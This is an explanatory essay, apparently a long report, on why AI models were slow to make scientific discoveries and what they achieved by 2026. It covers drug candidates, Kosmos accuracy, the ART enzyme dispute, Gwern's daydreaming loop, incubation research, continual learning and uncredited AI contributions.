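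Robin analyzed the data and proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, which acts in the same way as Y-27632 and which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma. Robin calculated that ripasudil had increased engulfing 7.5-fold, but people who analyzed the data got 1.75-fold, so the size of the effect remained very uncertain. Analysts have to decide which signals count as live single cells, and Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that such choices can change the conclusions.

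The idea was probably new in a narrow sense. Ghareeb and colleagues write that other researchers had suggested drugs of this class for the wet form of macular degeneration, but that nobody had proposed using their effect on engulfing to treat the dry form. Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues had already built a way to screen for substances with this effect, described in *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform* (2020).

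Ghareeb and colleagues claim that Robin automated the "key intellectual steps" of the scientific process. But it couldn't write a protocol precise enough to follow in the laboratory, and its data analysis depended heavily on prompts from experts. Treatments found this way would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, according to Nature Asia's coverage of the Robin and Co-Scientist papers, which Nature published in May 2026. So Robin has produced a reasonable candidate for a treatment, roughly what Swanson had when he suggested fish oil.

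### When the laboratory returns a number

Experiments are less of an obstacle when they are quick and produce a clear score, as in OpenAI's laboratory projects. In a project with the company Red Queen Bio, GPT-5 suggested changes to a standard procedure for copying DNA, and people carried them out. In another with Ginkgo Bioworks, it designed batches of experiments for an automated laboratory to find cheaper ways to make proteins outside living cells. OpenAI reported improvements in both. The approach resembles AlphaEvolve's search, except that a laboratory, rather than a program, scores the candidates. This is useful engineering, but finding a better way to make a protein doesn't require working out why a disease occurs.

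Machines could make discoveries this way long before language models existed. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes Adam, a robot that generated hypotheses from a computer model of yeast, tested them with its own equipment and used the results to choose the next experiments. It identified twelve genes responsible for particular chemical reactions in yeast. Adam had almost no knowledge compared with a language model, but it succeeded because the questions were narrow and it could run the same kind of test repeatedly.

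### Findings in data that already exist

A model can sometimes test a new hypothesis on old measurements, because researchers collect data for one purpose and rarely analyze them for every other purpose they could serve. The argument from missing experiments is therefore too strong if it implies that every discovery needs a new experiment.

A scientist gives Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, a dataset and a research objective, and it spends up to 12 hours analyzing the data and searching the literature. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code in an average run. Of the seven findings they present, three reproduce results that people had already obtained, and four add something new, such as statistical evidence that high blood levels of the enzyme SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart.

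Mitchener and colleagues had experts check 102 statements from three of Kosmos's reports. The experts supported 79.4% of them, but the rate depended heavily on the type of statement:

| Type of statement | Share that experts supported |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claims from the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretations that combine the two | 57.9% |

The interpretations are the closest to discoveries, and Kosmos was wrong about them nearly half the time. The percentages imply that only 19 of the 102 statements were interpretations and that the experts supported 11 of them, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. A system that runs so many analyses also risks finding effects by chance. An average run includes 166 attempts at data analysis. If each tested a single effect that didn't exist, about eight would still pass the usual 5% threshold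 for significance.

The research groups that worked with Kosmos estimated that one full run did work that would have taken them about six months. Mitchener and colleagues calculated a figure of about four months, assuming that an expert needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours for each analysis. That calculation is generous, because an expert might have reached the same finding after reading far fewer than the 1,500 papers that Kosmos read.

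One of the reproduced findings illustrates the limit of old data. Other researchers had cooled the brains of mice, which protected the brains from injury, and measured the chemicals in them. Kosmos received these measurements and correctly found that the largest changes were in nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Cells can get more nucleotides by recycling old material or by making them from scratch. Kosmos concluded that the mice were recycling, but Mitchener and colleagues warn that this is not definitive. The data contain only the amount of each chemical at one moment. Distinguishing the two explanations would require measuring how fast the cells make and use these chemicals, which no further analysis of the same dataset can provide.

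Published facts might also be enough to suggest a treatment, though not to prove that it works. Ghareeb and colleagues give the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug that researchers are now developing to prevent hearing loss. Scientists understood how it acts on cells by 2010 but did not discover that it protects hearing until ten years later. Ghareeb and colleagues argue that this effect follows directly from what was already known, and they count similar delays of 22 years for ketamine and 13 years for the drug KarXT.

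These examples support Patel's intuition that the literature already contains valuable connections. But researchers found dabrafenib's effect on hearing by screening many drugs in a laboratory, and it is much easier to see why a drug should work once someone has shown that it does. To know how useful reading the literature would have been, we would also have to count the drugs that had equally good published explanations but failed, including both of Peltz's choices.

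### Anthropic's enzymes and the Copenhagen group

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company had asked agents to search public DNA databases for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

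The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted to edit genes, and Amodei suggested that ART could be a new gene-editing mechanism. But according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, the enzyme was already known, and researchers have yet to establish what ART does. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results "very interesting" but preliminary.

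Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says that they had found the associated RNA molecules, which Anthropic presented as Claude's key contribution, more than a year earlier. They had not published any of this work, but they had shared their main findings with Claude while regularly using it over three years to write code and draft manuscripts. Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on those findings.

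Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists have no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. Mestre has not presented direct evidence for the possibility he raised. The overlap alone proves little, because both groups were analyzing the same public data. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that the data included measurements from a 2022 experiment, which Anthropic says its agents found on their own. But Anthropic did not publish its exact prompts, so outsiders can't check how much guidance the agents had.

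If Mestre is right about the dates, ART was not a discovery in the strict sense, because his group already knew about it. It is still good evidence that public data contain findings that nobody has published, since a person found the pattern there and a model apparently did too. But the pattern alone is not enough to determine whether ART can edit genes.

### How much the missing laboratory explains

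The argument that a lack of experiments held models back correctly predicts that mathematics would lead, because a mathematician can settle a question without running a physical experiment. It also helps explain why biology did not come first, although Amodei had expected it to.

Lack of access to experiments doesn't explain the slow progress before 2025. The models of 2023 didn't need a laboratory to prove theorems, yet they proved almost nothing new. They must have lacked something else, which would probably have held them back in biology as well. The seven systems that missed the hypothesis about tails failed before any experiment could have made a difference.

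People could also run experiments to test models' ideas. Demski's chemist tried a model's suggestion, and it worked. If testing had been the only obstacle, biologists in 2023 could have asked a chatbot for hypotheses, tested the best ones and soon had a steady supply of discoveries.

As ideas improve, experiments become a tighter limit on discovery. Suppose a laboratory can run 20 tests a year. If one idea in 1,000 is good, the laboratory will make a discovery about once in 50 years, and the obvious remedy is better ideas. If one idea in ten is good, it will make two discoveries a year, and even a perfect model could raise that only to 20 unless someone built more laboratories or sped up the tests. A mathematician with a proof checker has no comparable limit. The quality of their ideas was probably what mainly held back early models, but in some parts of biology the ideas of the best models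 of 2026 may already be good enough that testing is the main limit.

Improvements in medicine would also take longer to appear. FutureHouse first reported on ripasudil in May 2025. Dry macular degeneration usually worsens slowly, so even if the drug works, a trial showing this would probably take years. The lack of a cure by late 2026 is therefore very weak evidence about the ideas that models produced in 2025.

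## Learning that lasts and thinking between tasks

A trial of ripasudil would last longer than any session with a model. A doctor running the trial would learn from each setback and might think of a better drug while doing something else. A model with frozen weights does not, by itself, learn from setbacks or keep thinking about the problem between sessions.

In *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern Branwen (2025) offered both limitations, the lack of lasting learning and the lack of thinking between tasks, as answers to Patel's question. The two are separate, because a system could overcome either one without the other. For example, it could save every lesson but still run only when prompted.

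Gwern compared a frozen model, which no longer learns, to a person with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new lasting memories. He knew of no such person who had produced a major new idea, and he thought the lack of learning might be enough by itself to explain why models were slow to make discoveries. A mind that can't learn has to stay close to what it already knows, and most ideas that close are familiar or nearly so.

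The comparison with severe amnesia is weaker than it sounds. The condition is rare and few of the people who have it were researchers, so we would expect few discoveries from them anyway. They can also lose track of a problem within minutes. A model is more like a mathematician who has one very long day to finish, because it can work for hours with hundreds of pages of its own notes in its context, the text it can take into account at once.

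Gwern contrasted language models' lack of idle thought with the way people keep having ideas about things they aren't working on, such as a clever retort thought of hours too late. The idea for his essay came to him while he was writing about the aesthetics of video games. In his experience, such thoughts stop during intense work and surge when he takes a break. He suspected that they are connected to the default mode network, a set of brain regions that are active when a person isn't concentrating on anything.

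### A loop for daydreaming

Gwern guessed that the brain might be combining memories at random in the background and making a person aware of only the interesting results. He didn't claim to know this. But he thought developers could easily build something similar around a language model:

1. The software picks two stored pieces of text at random.
2. A prompt asks the model for a connection between them that isn't obvious. It suggests looking for an analogy, a problem that both share, a contradiction, or a way to combine them.
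3. Another prompt asks the model to act as a critic and score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The software stores the ideas that score well, so it can later combine them with other things.
5. It starts again with two more pieces of text.

Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis suits this loop because it needed only two published facts. Gwern thought pairs would usually be enough even for ideas that need three parts, because if any two make an interesting combination, the loop stores it and can add the third later. He accepted that the loop would miss ideas whose parts are interesting only when all three are combined.

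The critic is the weak point. Gwern himself worried that the search might be "dangerously self-adversarial", meaning that it could find ideas the critic wrongly accepts, and he asked whether something more reliable should review ideas before the software stores them. As with AlphaEvolve, later ideas can build on any mistake that gets through. Suppose the store starts with 1,000 true findings and each round adds 100 ideas, of which 10 are true. After 100 rounds, 18% of the store is true, and both ideas in a random pair are true only about one time in 30.

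Gwern estimated that a model would need no more than about 20 units of background computing for every unit used on users' requests. He based this rough guess on the human example, and also wrote that a good system might cost 100 times as much per task. He expected few users to pay for this. AI companies might, because they could train cheaper models on the best ideas, and competitors couldn't easily extract those ideas from the cheaper models, since they wouldn't know what to ask. The price no longer looks prohibitive for research. The tokens for OpenAI's August results cost about $200 per solution, and 20 times that is about $4,000.

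Gwern wrote in the essay that no language model system did anything like this at the time. Some later systems have parts of the loop. Sony's Hakken looks for undocumented links between biomedical entities, and AlphaEvolve builds on its best earlier programs. But biologists helped choose which of Hakken's predictions to test, and AlphaEvolve works towards a user-defined score. Their successes are therefore weak evidence about what a model would find by combining random memories and judging the results itself.

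### Whether the ideas would run out

A loop like this might find the easy connections and then produce nothing more. Gwern answered this worry with an economic model from Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), which treats ideas as recipes. Each of *N* ingredients is either in a recipe or not, so there are 2^*N* possible recipes. Every recipe has a random value, and people use only the best one they have found.

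Suppose the chance that a recipe's value exceeds *x* is e^(−*x*), which is an exponential distribution. After *K* recipes, the best value *Z* will be roughly where we expect one recipe to do better:

*K* × e^(−*Z*) ≈ 1, so *Z* ≈ ln *K*

The best value among a thousand recipes is about 6.9, and among a million it is about 13.8. Each further improvement of 6.9 takes a thousand times as many recipes, which is why a search through a fixed list slows down so much. But if people try every combination of *N* ingredients, *K* = 2^*N* and the best value is about 0.69 × *N*. Doubling the number of ingredients from 20 to 40 doubles the best value from about 14 to 28. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so does the best value, even though good recipes keep getting rarer.

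But someone has to evaluate all those recipes, and there are about a million with 20 ingredients and about a trillion with 40. Jones repeats a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof, suggesting that most combinations are as unappealing as chicken ice cream. Jones says the real limit is our ability to process combinations, and in his model a growing number of researchers evaluates them.

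Gwern's loop tests pairs, so it needs much less computation, but Jones's result doesn't carry over directly. Twenty ingredients make 190 pairs and 40 make 780, so the best value rises only from about 5.2 to 6.7. Each further doubling of the ingredients adds about 1.4. The loop can reach larger combinations only by building on stored pairs that the critic rated highly.

The outlook is better if a few ideas are far more valuable than the rest. If the chance that an idea's value exceeds *x* is 1/*x*² instead of e^(−*x*), the best pair improves in proportion to the number of ingredients. Jones thinks a Pareto distribution like this one may describe the real world, but he wanted a model that didn't assume it. So his work shows that a growing store can produce a steady stream of better ideas, but it doesn't show that this particular loop would do so.

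### Breaks, sleep and insight

Psychologists have tested whether people make progress on problems they have put aside, an effect called incubation. In a typical experiment, everyone spends the same total time working on a problem, but one group takes a break in the middle.

*Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) combined earlier studies and found that breaks helped people solve problems. *Don't Wait to Incubate* (Gilhooly, Georgiou and colleagues, 2012) reports that the analysis covered 117 studies and found an average benefit of 0.32 standard deviations. That would put an average person who took a break ahead of about 63% of those who didn't. The benefit was 0.65 for tasks with many possible answers, such as listing unusual uses for a brick. *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) found a similar average of 0.39 across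 52 studies.

The two analyses differ on whether it matters what people do during the break. Sio and Ormerod found a smaller benefit when people spent it on a demanding task, but Liu and colleagues found that this made little difference. Sio and Ormerod also found that breaks helped more when people had worked on the problem longer beforehand, which fits the common story of a scientist who struggles with a problem for weeks and then thinks of the answer on a walk.

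For language models, it matters why breaks help. Gilhooly and colleagues describe three possible reasons: people may secretly keep working on the problem, they may forget a wrong approach and come back with a fresh look, or the brain may work on the problem unconsciously. Only unconscious work would be a reason to build Gwern's loop. A developer can replace secret work by giving the model more time, and a new session gives it a fresh look. Amnesia is an advantage here, because the model forgets a wrong approach much more completely than a person can.

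Gilhooly and colleagues tried to tell these explanations apart by giving 184 students the brick task. Students who took a four-minute break right after hearing the instructions, before they had any wrong approach to forget, benefited more than students who took the break after five minutes of work. During the break, students did anagrams or rotated shapes in their heads, and their scores on those tasks gave no sign that they were also thinking about bricks. This is decent evidence for unconscious work. But the researchers found no difference between the effects of anagrams and shapes, and anagrams should have interfered more if the brain had been searching for uses in words.

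Research on sleep has reported larger effects, but there is less agreement about them. *Insights into sleep's role for insight* (Verleger, Rose and colleagues, 2013) describes a number puzzle with a hidden shortcut that about 20% of people normally discover. A night of sleep tripled that share. *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot* (2021) reports the effect of a short nap on a similar puzzle. Of the people who only drifted into the lightest stage of sleep, 83% found the rule, compared with 30% of those who stayed awake and 14% of those who slept more deeply.

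Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025), in *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments*, repeated the nap procedure with a different task and got nearly the opposite result. People judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, and partway through, the color of the dots began to indicate the answer. After the nap, 86% of the deeper sleepers discovered this, compared with 64% of the light sleepers and 56% of those who stayed awake. Only the difference between deeper sleep and staying awake was statistically significant, and the researchers hadn't set out to test it. With 68 people in the analysis, neither ordering deserves much weight.

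The results for other problems are just as mixed. *Sleep Facilitates Problem Solving With No Additional Gain Through Targeted Memory Reactivation* (2021) reports that a night's sleep helped people solve a video-game problem they had failed to solve. *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks* (2018) found that neither sleep nor a break helped. *REM sleep favors the restructuring of problem-related semantic associations* (2026) found that dreaming sleep linked more distant ideas in people's memories, an effect very close to what Gwern had in mind, but didn't make them more likely to solve the riddle. *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation* (2025) found that daydreaming during a break had no observable effect on tasks with many possible answers.

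So breaks probably do help people, but the evidence that daydreaming is the reason is weak. These experiments lasted minutes or a night and mostly used puzzles with known answers, so we can't infer from them how often a scientist's important ideas come from unprompted thought.

### The argument over continual learning

Patel came to see the lack of lasting learning as the main obstacle to useful AI in general. In a June essay, Patel (2025) described spending over a hundred hours on tools to edit transcripts and pick clips for his podcast. The models did these jobs about half as well as he wanted and didn't improve from one session to the next. If he rewrote a model's bad paragraph and explained why, its next suggestions were better, but only until the session ended.

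He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written instructions to the next. Nobody learns to play that way, however good the instructions become. He thought there was a 50 percent chance that models would learn on the job as well as people do by 2032.

Ryan Greenblatt, who also tested models on two-hop questions, replied that he thought people mostly learn on the job by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles RL. On this view, models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples to learn the same thing, but these are differences of degree, and developers were already reducing them. He also pointed out that models couldn't match programmers who had only three hours for a task. A person has little time to benefit from learning on the job in three hours, so the models must have been failing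 for other reasons. The same argument applies to discovery, because if early models couldn't write a decent short proof in one session, remembering the session would have helped them very little.

In a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked Amodei when a model would be as good as a video editor with six months' experience. Amodei said that broad training, together with what a model learns from its context, might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". He compared learning from context to human learning on the job, though "a little weaker and a little short term". He also saw a good chance that developers would solve continual learning itself within a year or two. Two months earlier, Patel had written that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years, though he expected companies to release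 early versions sooner.

Amodei's best evidence was programming, where he rarely heard complaints that a model hadn't worked at the company for a year. Patel replied that programming already has an external memory, the code itself, and that few other jobs do. Amodei took this as support for his own view, because it means a model can read in minutes what a new employee takes months to learn. Both are right about programming, but they disagree about how much of other work people can write down.

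Mathematics is like programming in that a mathematician can use a theorem without knowing how it was discovered, and its statement and proof are already text. Biologists may never write down much of what they learn in a laboratory, such as how healthy cells look before an experiment. If the lack of lasting memory held models back, we would therefore expect them to make discoveries in mathematics before biology, but we would also expect this because proofs are easy to check.

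### Longer contexts, notes and new weights

The simplest way to make a model remember is to keep everything in its context. Amodei mentioned contexts of a million tokens and said that making them longer was an engineering problem, not a research one. A person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need about 1,000 hours, or six months, to read 15 million words, which is around 20 million tokens.

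Long contexts take a lot of memory because the model has to keep numbers from every layer for every token. In one common 70-billion-parameter design, these take up a third of a megabyte per token. At that rate, storing six months of reading for a single user would fill more than 80 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Newer designs may need much less. Patel also raised reports that models use very long contexts poorly. Amodei thought this could happen when developers train a model on shorter contexts.

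Scaffolds save memory by replacing old text with summaries. In 2025, Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sometimes undid a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. A model doing research could lose the record of a failed experiment in the same way and then repeat the experiment.

Developers can also change the model's weights. Gwern pointed to dynamic evaluation, an old technique that keeps training a model on the text it is processing. In another reply to Patel's essay, one of the forecasters behind the scenario AI 2027 imagined companies adding a round of training every week and eventually every day, partly on records of real work. Something like this already happens slowly, since each new version of a model can learn from text and results that appeared after the previous one.

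Changing a model's weights to teach it new facts could make those facts less useful for discovery, even though it sounds more like human learning. Detkov and colleagues found that models combine facts from a prompt much more reliably than facts they have to recall, so a note in the prompt is probably the better way to remember a specific finding. Changing the weights is more promising for skills that nobody can put into a note, such as playing the saxophone, which is Patel's example.

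### How long the discoveries of 2026 took

A lack of lasting memory probably wasn't what prevented models from making discoveries, since they have made many in a few hours each. OpenAI's October results took an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, and the proof of the gluon formula took about 12 hours. A model can keep that much work in its context or in notes. These figures don't rule out that OpenAI saved something from earlier attempts or trained the model on them, but they suggest that one good session was enough for many open problems in mathematics.

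The longest proofs can exceed a model's context. At ten tokens a line, the 17 million lines of Lean for the Riemann Hypothesis would come to 170 million tokens, far more than the contexts that Amodei described in February. Some kind of software must have stored the finished parts while Claude worked on others. A proof checker makes this kind of memory unusually reliable, because once Lean has accepted a step, the model can use it without keeping its proof in context. Alpöge also remembered the plan, so the model didn't have to keep track of it.

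These results also didn't require a model to think unprompted. People supplied the problems, so the results don't show whether a model left to think on its own would find anything. They do refute the stronger form of the amnesia argument, that a system which can't learn from its own work must stay close to what people already know.

Lasting learning may matter more for choosing what to work on. GPT-4.1 became much better at predicting which research method would perform best after Wen and colleagues trained it on outcomes from published papers. A model that runs its own experiments could collect many more outcomes, including unpublished failures, but if its weights were frozen, its judgment could improve only through the notes it kept.

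## Discoveries nobody asked for, noticed or credited

Models may have made discoveries that nobody counted. The Marginal Revolution blogger who raised Patel's question again in 2025 had joked two years earlier, "I think they have, we just haven't asked them." He had since become less sure, but he could still have been partly right. A discovery could also go uncounted because nobody noticed it among a model's worse ideas, or because the person who used it never mentioned the model.

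### Putting thousands of problems to a model

By October 2026 OpenAI had asked its AI to solve about 4,000 math problems. A single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of the 372 results, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The prompt included encouragement such as "Even if the problem is “open,” the intention is that you should resolve it", according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and special cases for another 27%. The claimed full solutions number about 234, or 6% of the problems OpenAI tried.

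So the blogger's quip fits the models of 2026 fairly well. They could solve many open problems as soon as someone asked, and the person asking didn't always need to know much mathematics. *Q* quotes Anthropic's account of how Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann Hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. But even when the prompt was simple, the result may have relied heavily on experts who chose the problem, helped with the training or checked the answer.

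People had also asked earlier models, mostly without success. In The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough might also mean AI is getting better at knowing*, Noam Brown of OpenAI describes a Stanford mathematics professor who asked, each time OpenAI released a new reasoning model, whether it could solve a particular unsolved problem. Brown would send him the model's answer, and the professor would reply that it was wrong. After about a year, in the summer of 2025, the model still couldn't solve the problem, but it responded that it couldn't.

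A single stubborn problem is weak evidence. In *Terence Tao*, an interview from before the unit distance result of May 2026, Tao, a Fields medalist, told Patel about much broader attempts. AI had helped people solve about 50 of some 1,100 Erdős problems. Nearly all of the solved problems had almost no literature, since Erdős had mentioned them once or twice and perhaps a few people had tried them casually. A typical solution combined an obscure technique with some other published result. This is close to the kind of connection Patel had originally asked for, and he told Tao that it was already a lot of progress.

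Then the easy problems ran out. Tao knew of three attempts to give leading models every remaining Erdős problem. They produced minor observations and some solutions already in the literature, but no new solution found by a model alone. He said that in systematic studies, a model had perhaps a 1% or 2% chance of solving any given problem.

We can't compare this directly with OpenAI's 9%, because the problems were different. But people posed problems on a large scale both times, and the later model did far better, so a lack of questions can't have been the main obstacle. It also explains less and less in mathematics. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), 28 Fields medalists complain that AI companies now use open problems as a benchmark for new models. A model that can solve an open problem will therefore probably be tried on it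 soon after training.

Someone could test the blogger's quip on the models it was about. Open models from 2023 still run, and their training text can't include solutions from 2026. If one of them solved even a few of the 372 problems, that would show people had failed to ask. Much newer models did so badly on the Erdős problems that it would be surprising if a 2023 model solved many.

### Questions the model may have posed

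Several mathematicians suggested that the model itself had posed some of the October problems, according to a Scientific American report relayed by Infobae. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, because the questions were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this.

If they are right, it would be important evidence about research taste, since models have looked weakest at posing questions. But OpenAI needed about 4,000 problems, and the easiest way to get that many would be to have a model collect them from published papers. A question that looks too specialized for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of could have come from the last page of a specialist's article. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the list with a source for each problem.

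The closest cases to a model volunteering a discovery also began with a request, though a broad one. Anthropic's agents noticed ART because the company had asked them to look for interesting enzymes. After Claude's earlier progress on the Riemann Hypothesis, Andrew Sutherland of MIT said that AI could do interesting research, "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it", according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). Claude had a lot of freedom in how it worked, but Sumner had chosen the problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. These cases don't show what a model would bring up if nobody had asked it for a discovery.

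### Good ideas in a pile of bad ones

Patel asked Tao how anyone would notice a unifying idea among millions of AI-written papers. He gave the example of Bell Labs in the 1940s, where engineers wrote many papers on the details of sending signals over wires, and one paper introduced the bit. The bit proved important in many other fields, but someone had to recognize that it would be.

Tao thought AI had made producing ideas almost effortless, leaving people to evaluate them. Scientists can argue about one paper and agree within a few years, but they can't do this for a thousand new papers a day. If an expert needs 40 hours to understand each paper, a thousand a day would keep 5,000 experts reading full-time. At that rate, the 722 October manuscripts would take one person about 14 working years. Mathematicians can share that work, but only a few can read any particular paper.

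Careful reading may not be enough either. Tao pointed out that Copernicus's model of the planets was simpler than Ptolemy's but predicted their positions less accurately, until Kepler improved it. A reviewer comparing the predictions would have picked the wrong theory. An idea's value also depends on what later researchers do with it, so Tao doubted that developers could train models to recognize important ideas the way they train them to solve specific problems. But he suggested looking for traces of good ideas in citations and conference talks. As an example, he mentioned researchers who tracked copied typos in reference lists to estimate how often scientists cite papers without checking them.

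Poor writing makes good ideas harder to notice. Tao thought Darwin's plain English helped his theory spread, whereas Newton wrote in Latin, and his ideas spread widely only after others explained them more simply. Many of the October papers are similarly hard to follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favorite problems said it would have gone "straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor. Peter Woit of Columbia University complains in *Slopocalypse* that he scrolled through long lists of papers before realizing he had seen only a fraction of them.

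People can also overlook results in their own literature. According to Scientific American, Google's Gemini found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had solved one of Erdős's problems, though the paper's author didn't realize it. An idea in a private chat can easily be lost for good if even a published solution can go unnoticed for more than 40 years.

However, all this affects new concepts much more than solutions to known problems. A mathematician who sees a proof of a famous conjecture knows immediately why it would matter if it were correct. The valuable ideas may be inside the proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects mathematicians to do many new things with the clever ideas in all 372 sets of results if they come to understand them. We may therefore be underestimating what the models of 2026 contributed, as people in 1832 underestimated what Galois had.

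### Help that nobody mentions

In Demski's secondhand story, the chemist's synthesis worked after he took a model's advice. He found the suggestion so ordinary that he assumed the model had copied it from somewhere. If he published the synthesis, he would have to describe the setup that worked, but he would have little reason to say where the idea came from, just as researchers don't usually credit a search engine.

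Scientists also have reasons to keep quiet about a model's help. Their reputation depends on having ideas, and crediting a model takes away some of that reputation. It may also make reviewers suspicious of the rest of the paper. The people who do speak up are often enthusiasts. When Demski asked for confirmation of the story, one person cited a report by the immunologist Derya Unutmaz that OpenAI's o1-pro had come up with a new idea for immunotherapy. That person trusted Unutmaz's expertise, but others replied that he was an early tester and an avid fan of OpenAI, and asked whether the idea had worked.

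Reports of software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit, give some idea of how much AI's role might go unrecorded. *Q* compares the number of reports with the number that credit AI:

| Software | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 | Share of 2026 reports marked as AI finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 42% |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 46% |
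| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 1.3% |

By August 11, Microsoft had reported nearly 1,170 more vulnerabilities than the 760 or so expected at its 2025 rate, but only 26 of its reports mention AI. If AI caused most of the increase, almost all of its contribution went uncredited. But companies may have spent more on ordinary searches because they feared attackers with AI, so we can't count every extra report as a hidden AI discovery.

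Software that detects AI-written text wouldn't help much in finding hidden discoveries, because someone can get the key idea from a model and then write every word themselves, or have the idea alone and use a model only to polish their English.

Johannes Schmitt, a Swiss mathematician, openly credited AI for its part in his work. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes a paper in which he labeled every paragraph as written by a person or by AI, with links to the prompts and transcripts. GPT-5 had solved an open problem using techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry than usual, and Schmitt said it had no human help. Gemini 3 Pro also contributed proofs, Claude wrote some of the text, and other AI tools produced the Lean code.

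This is far more informative than OpenAI's October release, which included prompts for only ten of the proofs. But labeling every paragraph takes a lot of time, and the labels record who wrote a paragraph, which isn't always who had the idea. They also can't fully separate the person's contributions from the model's, because the person writes the prompts and decides which answers to keep.

One commenter in Demski's thread pointed out that if people give themselves all the credit until a model can do every part of the work alone, the model's first independent discovery will look like a sudden jump, even though its contribution had been growing for years. Better records would show that growth. Some of the contrast between 2024 and 2026 could come from this way of assigning credit.

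### Announced successes and unannounced failures

The record is also biased in the other direction. Someone who tries a model with a 1.5% success rate on 600 problems can expect nine solutions, and may announce them without mentioning the 591 failures. Tao warned that people would see the successes on social media, try the same tools on their own favorite problems and usually fail. He wanted standard sets of problems, so that the evidence wouldn't depend on companies that publish only their successes.

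OpenAI at least said how many problems it had tried in October. Leech and colleagues note that its success rate was well below the 45% it had announced earlier. Without the full lists of problems, nobody outside the company can tell whether the earlier ones were easier or whether OpenAI counted them differently.

Companies can also claim too much of the credit for a result. When OpenAI announced its non-sofic group in a press release in August, it seemed to ignore two important recent papers by people, according to Scientific American. The mathematician Fournier-Facio argued that these papers showed people had not been stuck on the problem. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to credit the ideas correctly in their paper, but that the company's "big PR machine" wanted to sound as impressive as possible.

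### How much could be missing

Small ideas could be heavily undercounted. Millions of people use these models for their work, and nobody records most of the useful suggestions they get. If only one researcher in 50 mentions a model's help, the true number of such ideas is 50 times the number reported.

Models can't have made many large discoveries before 2025 that went uncredited, because a discovery still adds to the total even if a person takes all the credit. *Q* counts solutions to Ben Green's 100 open problems, a well-known list in number theory and related fields. Mathematicians solved just under two a year from 2019 to 2025, with no sign of an increase after chatbots appeared. Even if models had secretly produced every solution in 2023 and 2024, they would have solved only about four problems. On a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, people solved one in 2023 and one in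 2024.

The Erdős problems are a possible exception. Solutions seem to have increased in 2024, before models got credit for many of them, and *Q* has no good explanation for the increase. Researchers may have had help from models that they didn't mention. But the dates are unreliable, because *Q* uses the publication years of the papers cited on Bloom's website, and Bloom warns against using them that way.

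AI companies also had strong reasons to publicize a real discovery. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil was so eager to announce one that he presented ten already published solutions as new. OpenAI is unlikely to have had a major original proof in 2024 and kept quiet about it.

The record of discoveries is probably less complete in biology than in mathematics. A laboratory that tested a chatbot's suggestion in 2024 could still be writing up the experiment two years later, and it might never publish a failure. But if models had been supplying many good treatments, doctors would have noticed the treatments, regardless of who took the credit.

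## How much of AI research is discovery and how much is engineering

Nobody records most of the help that scientists get from models, but AI companies have begun to measure it in their own research. Their figures are hard to interpret without knowing how AI improves. If it improves mainly through small changes that a computer can test, models could speed up progress even while they remain poor at posing questions and inventing concepts. They may help much less if progress depends on a few ideas like the transformer.

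### What made training more efficient

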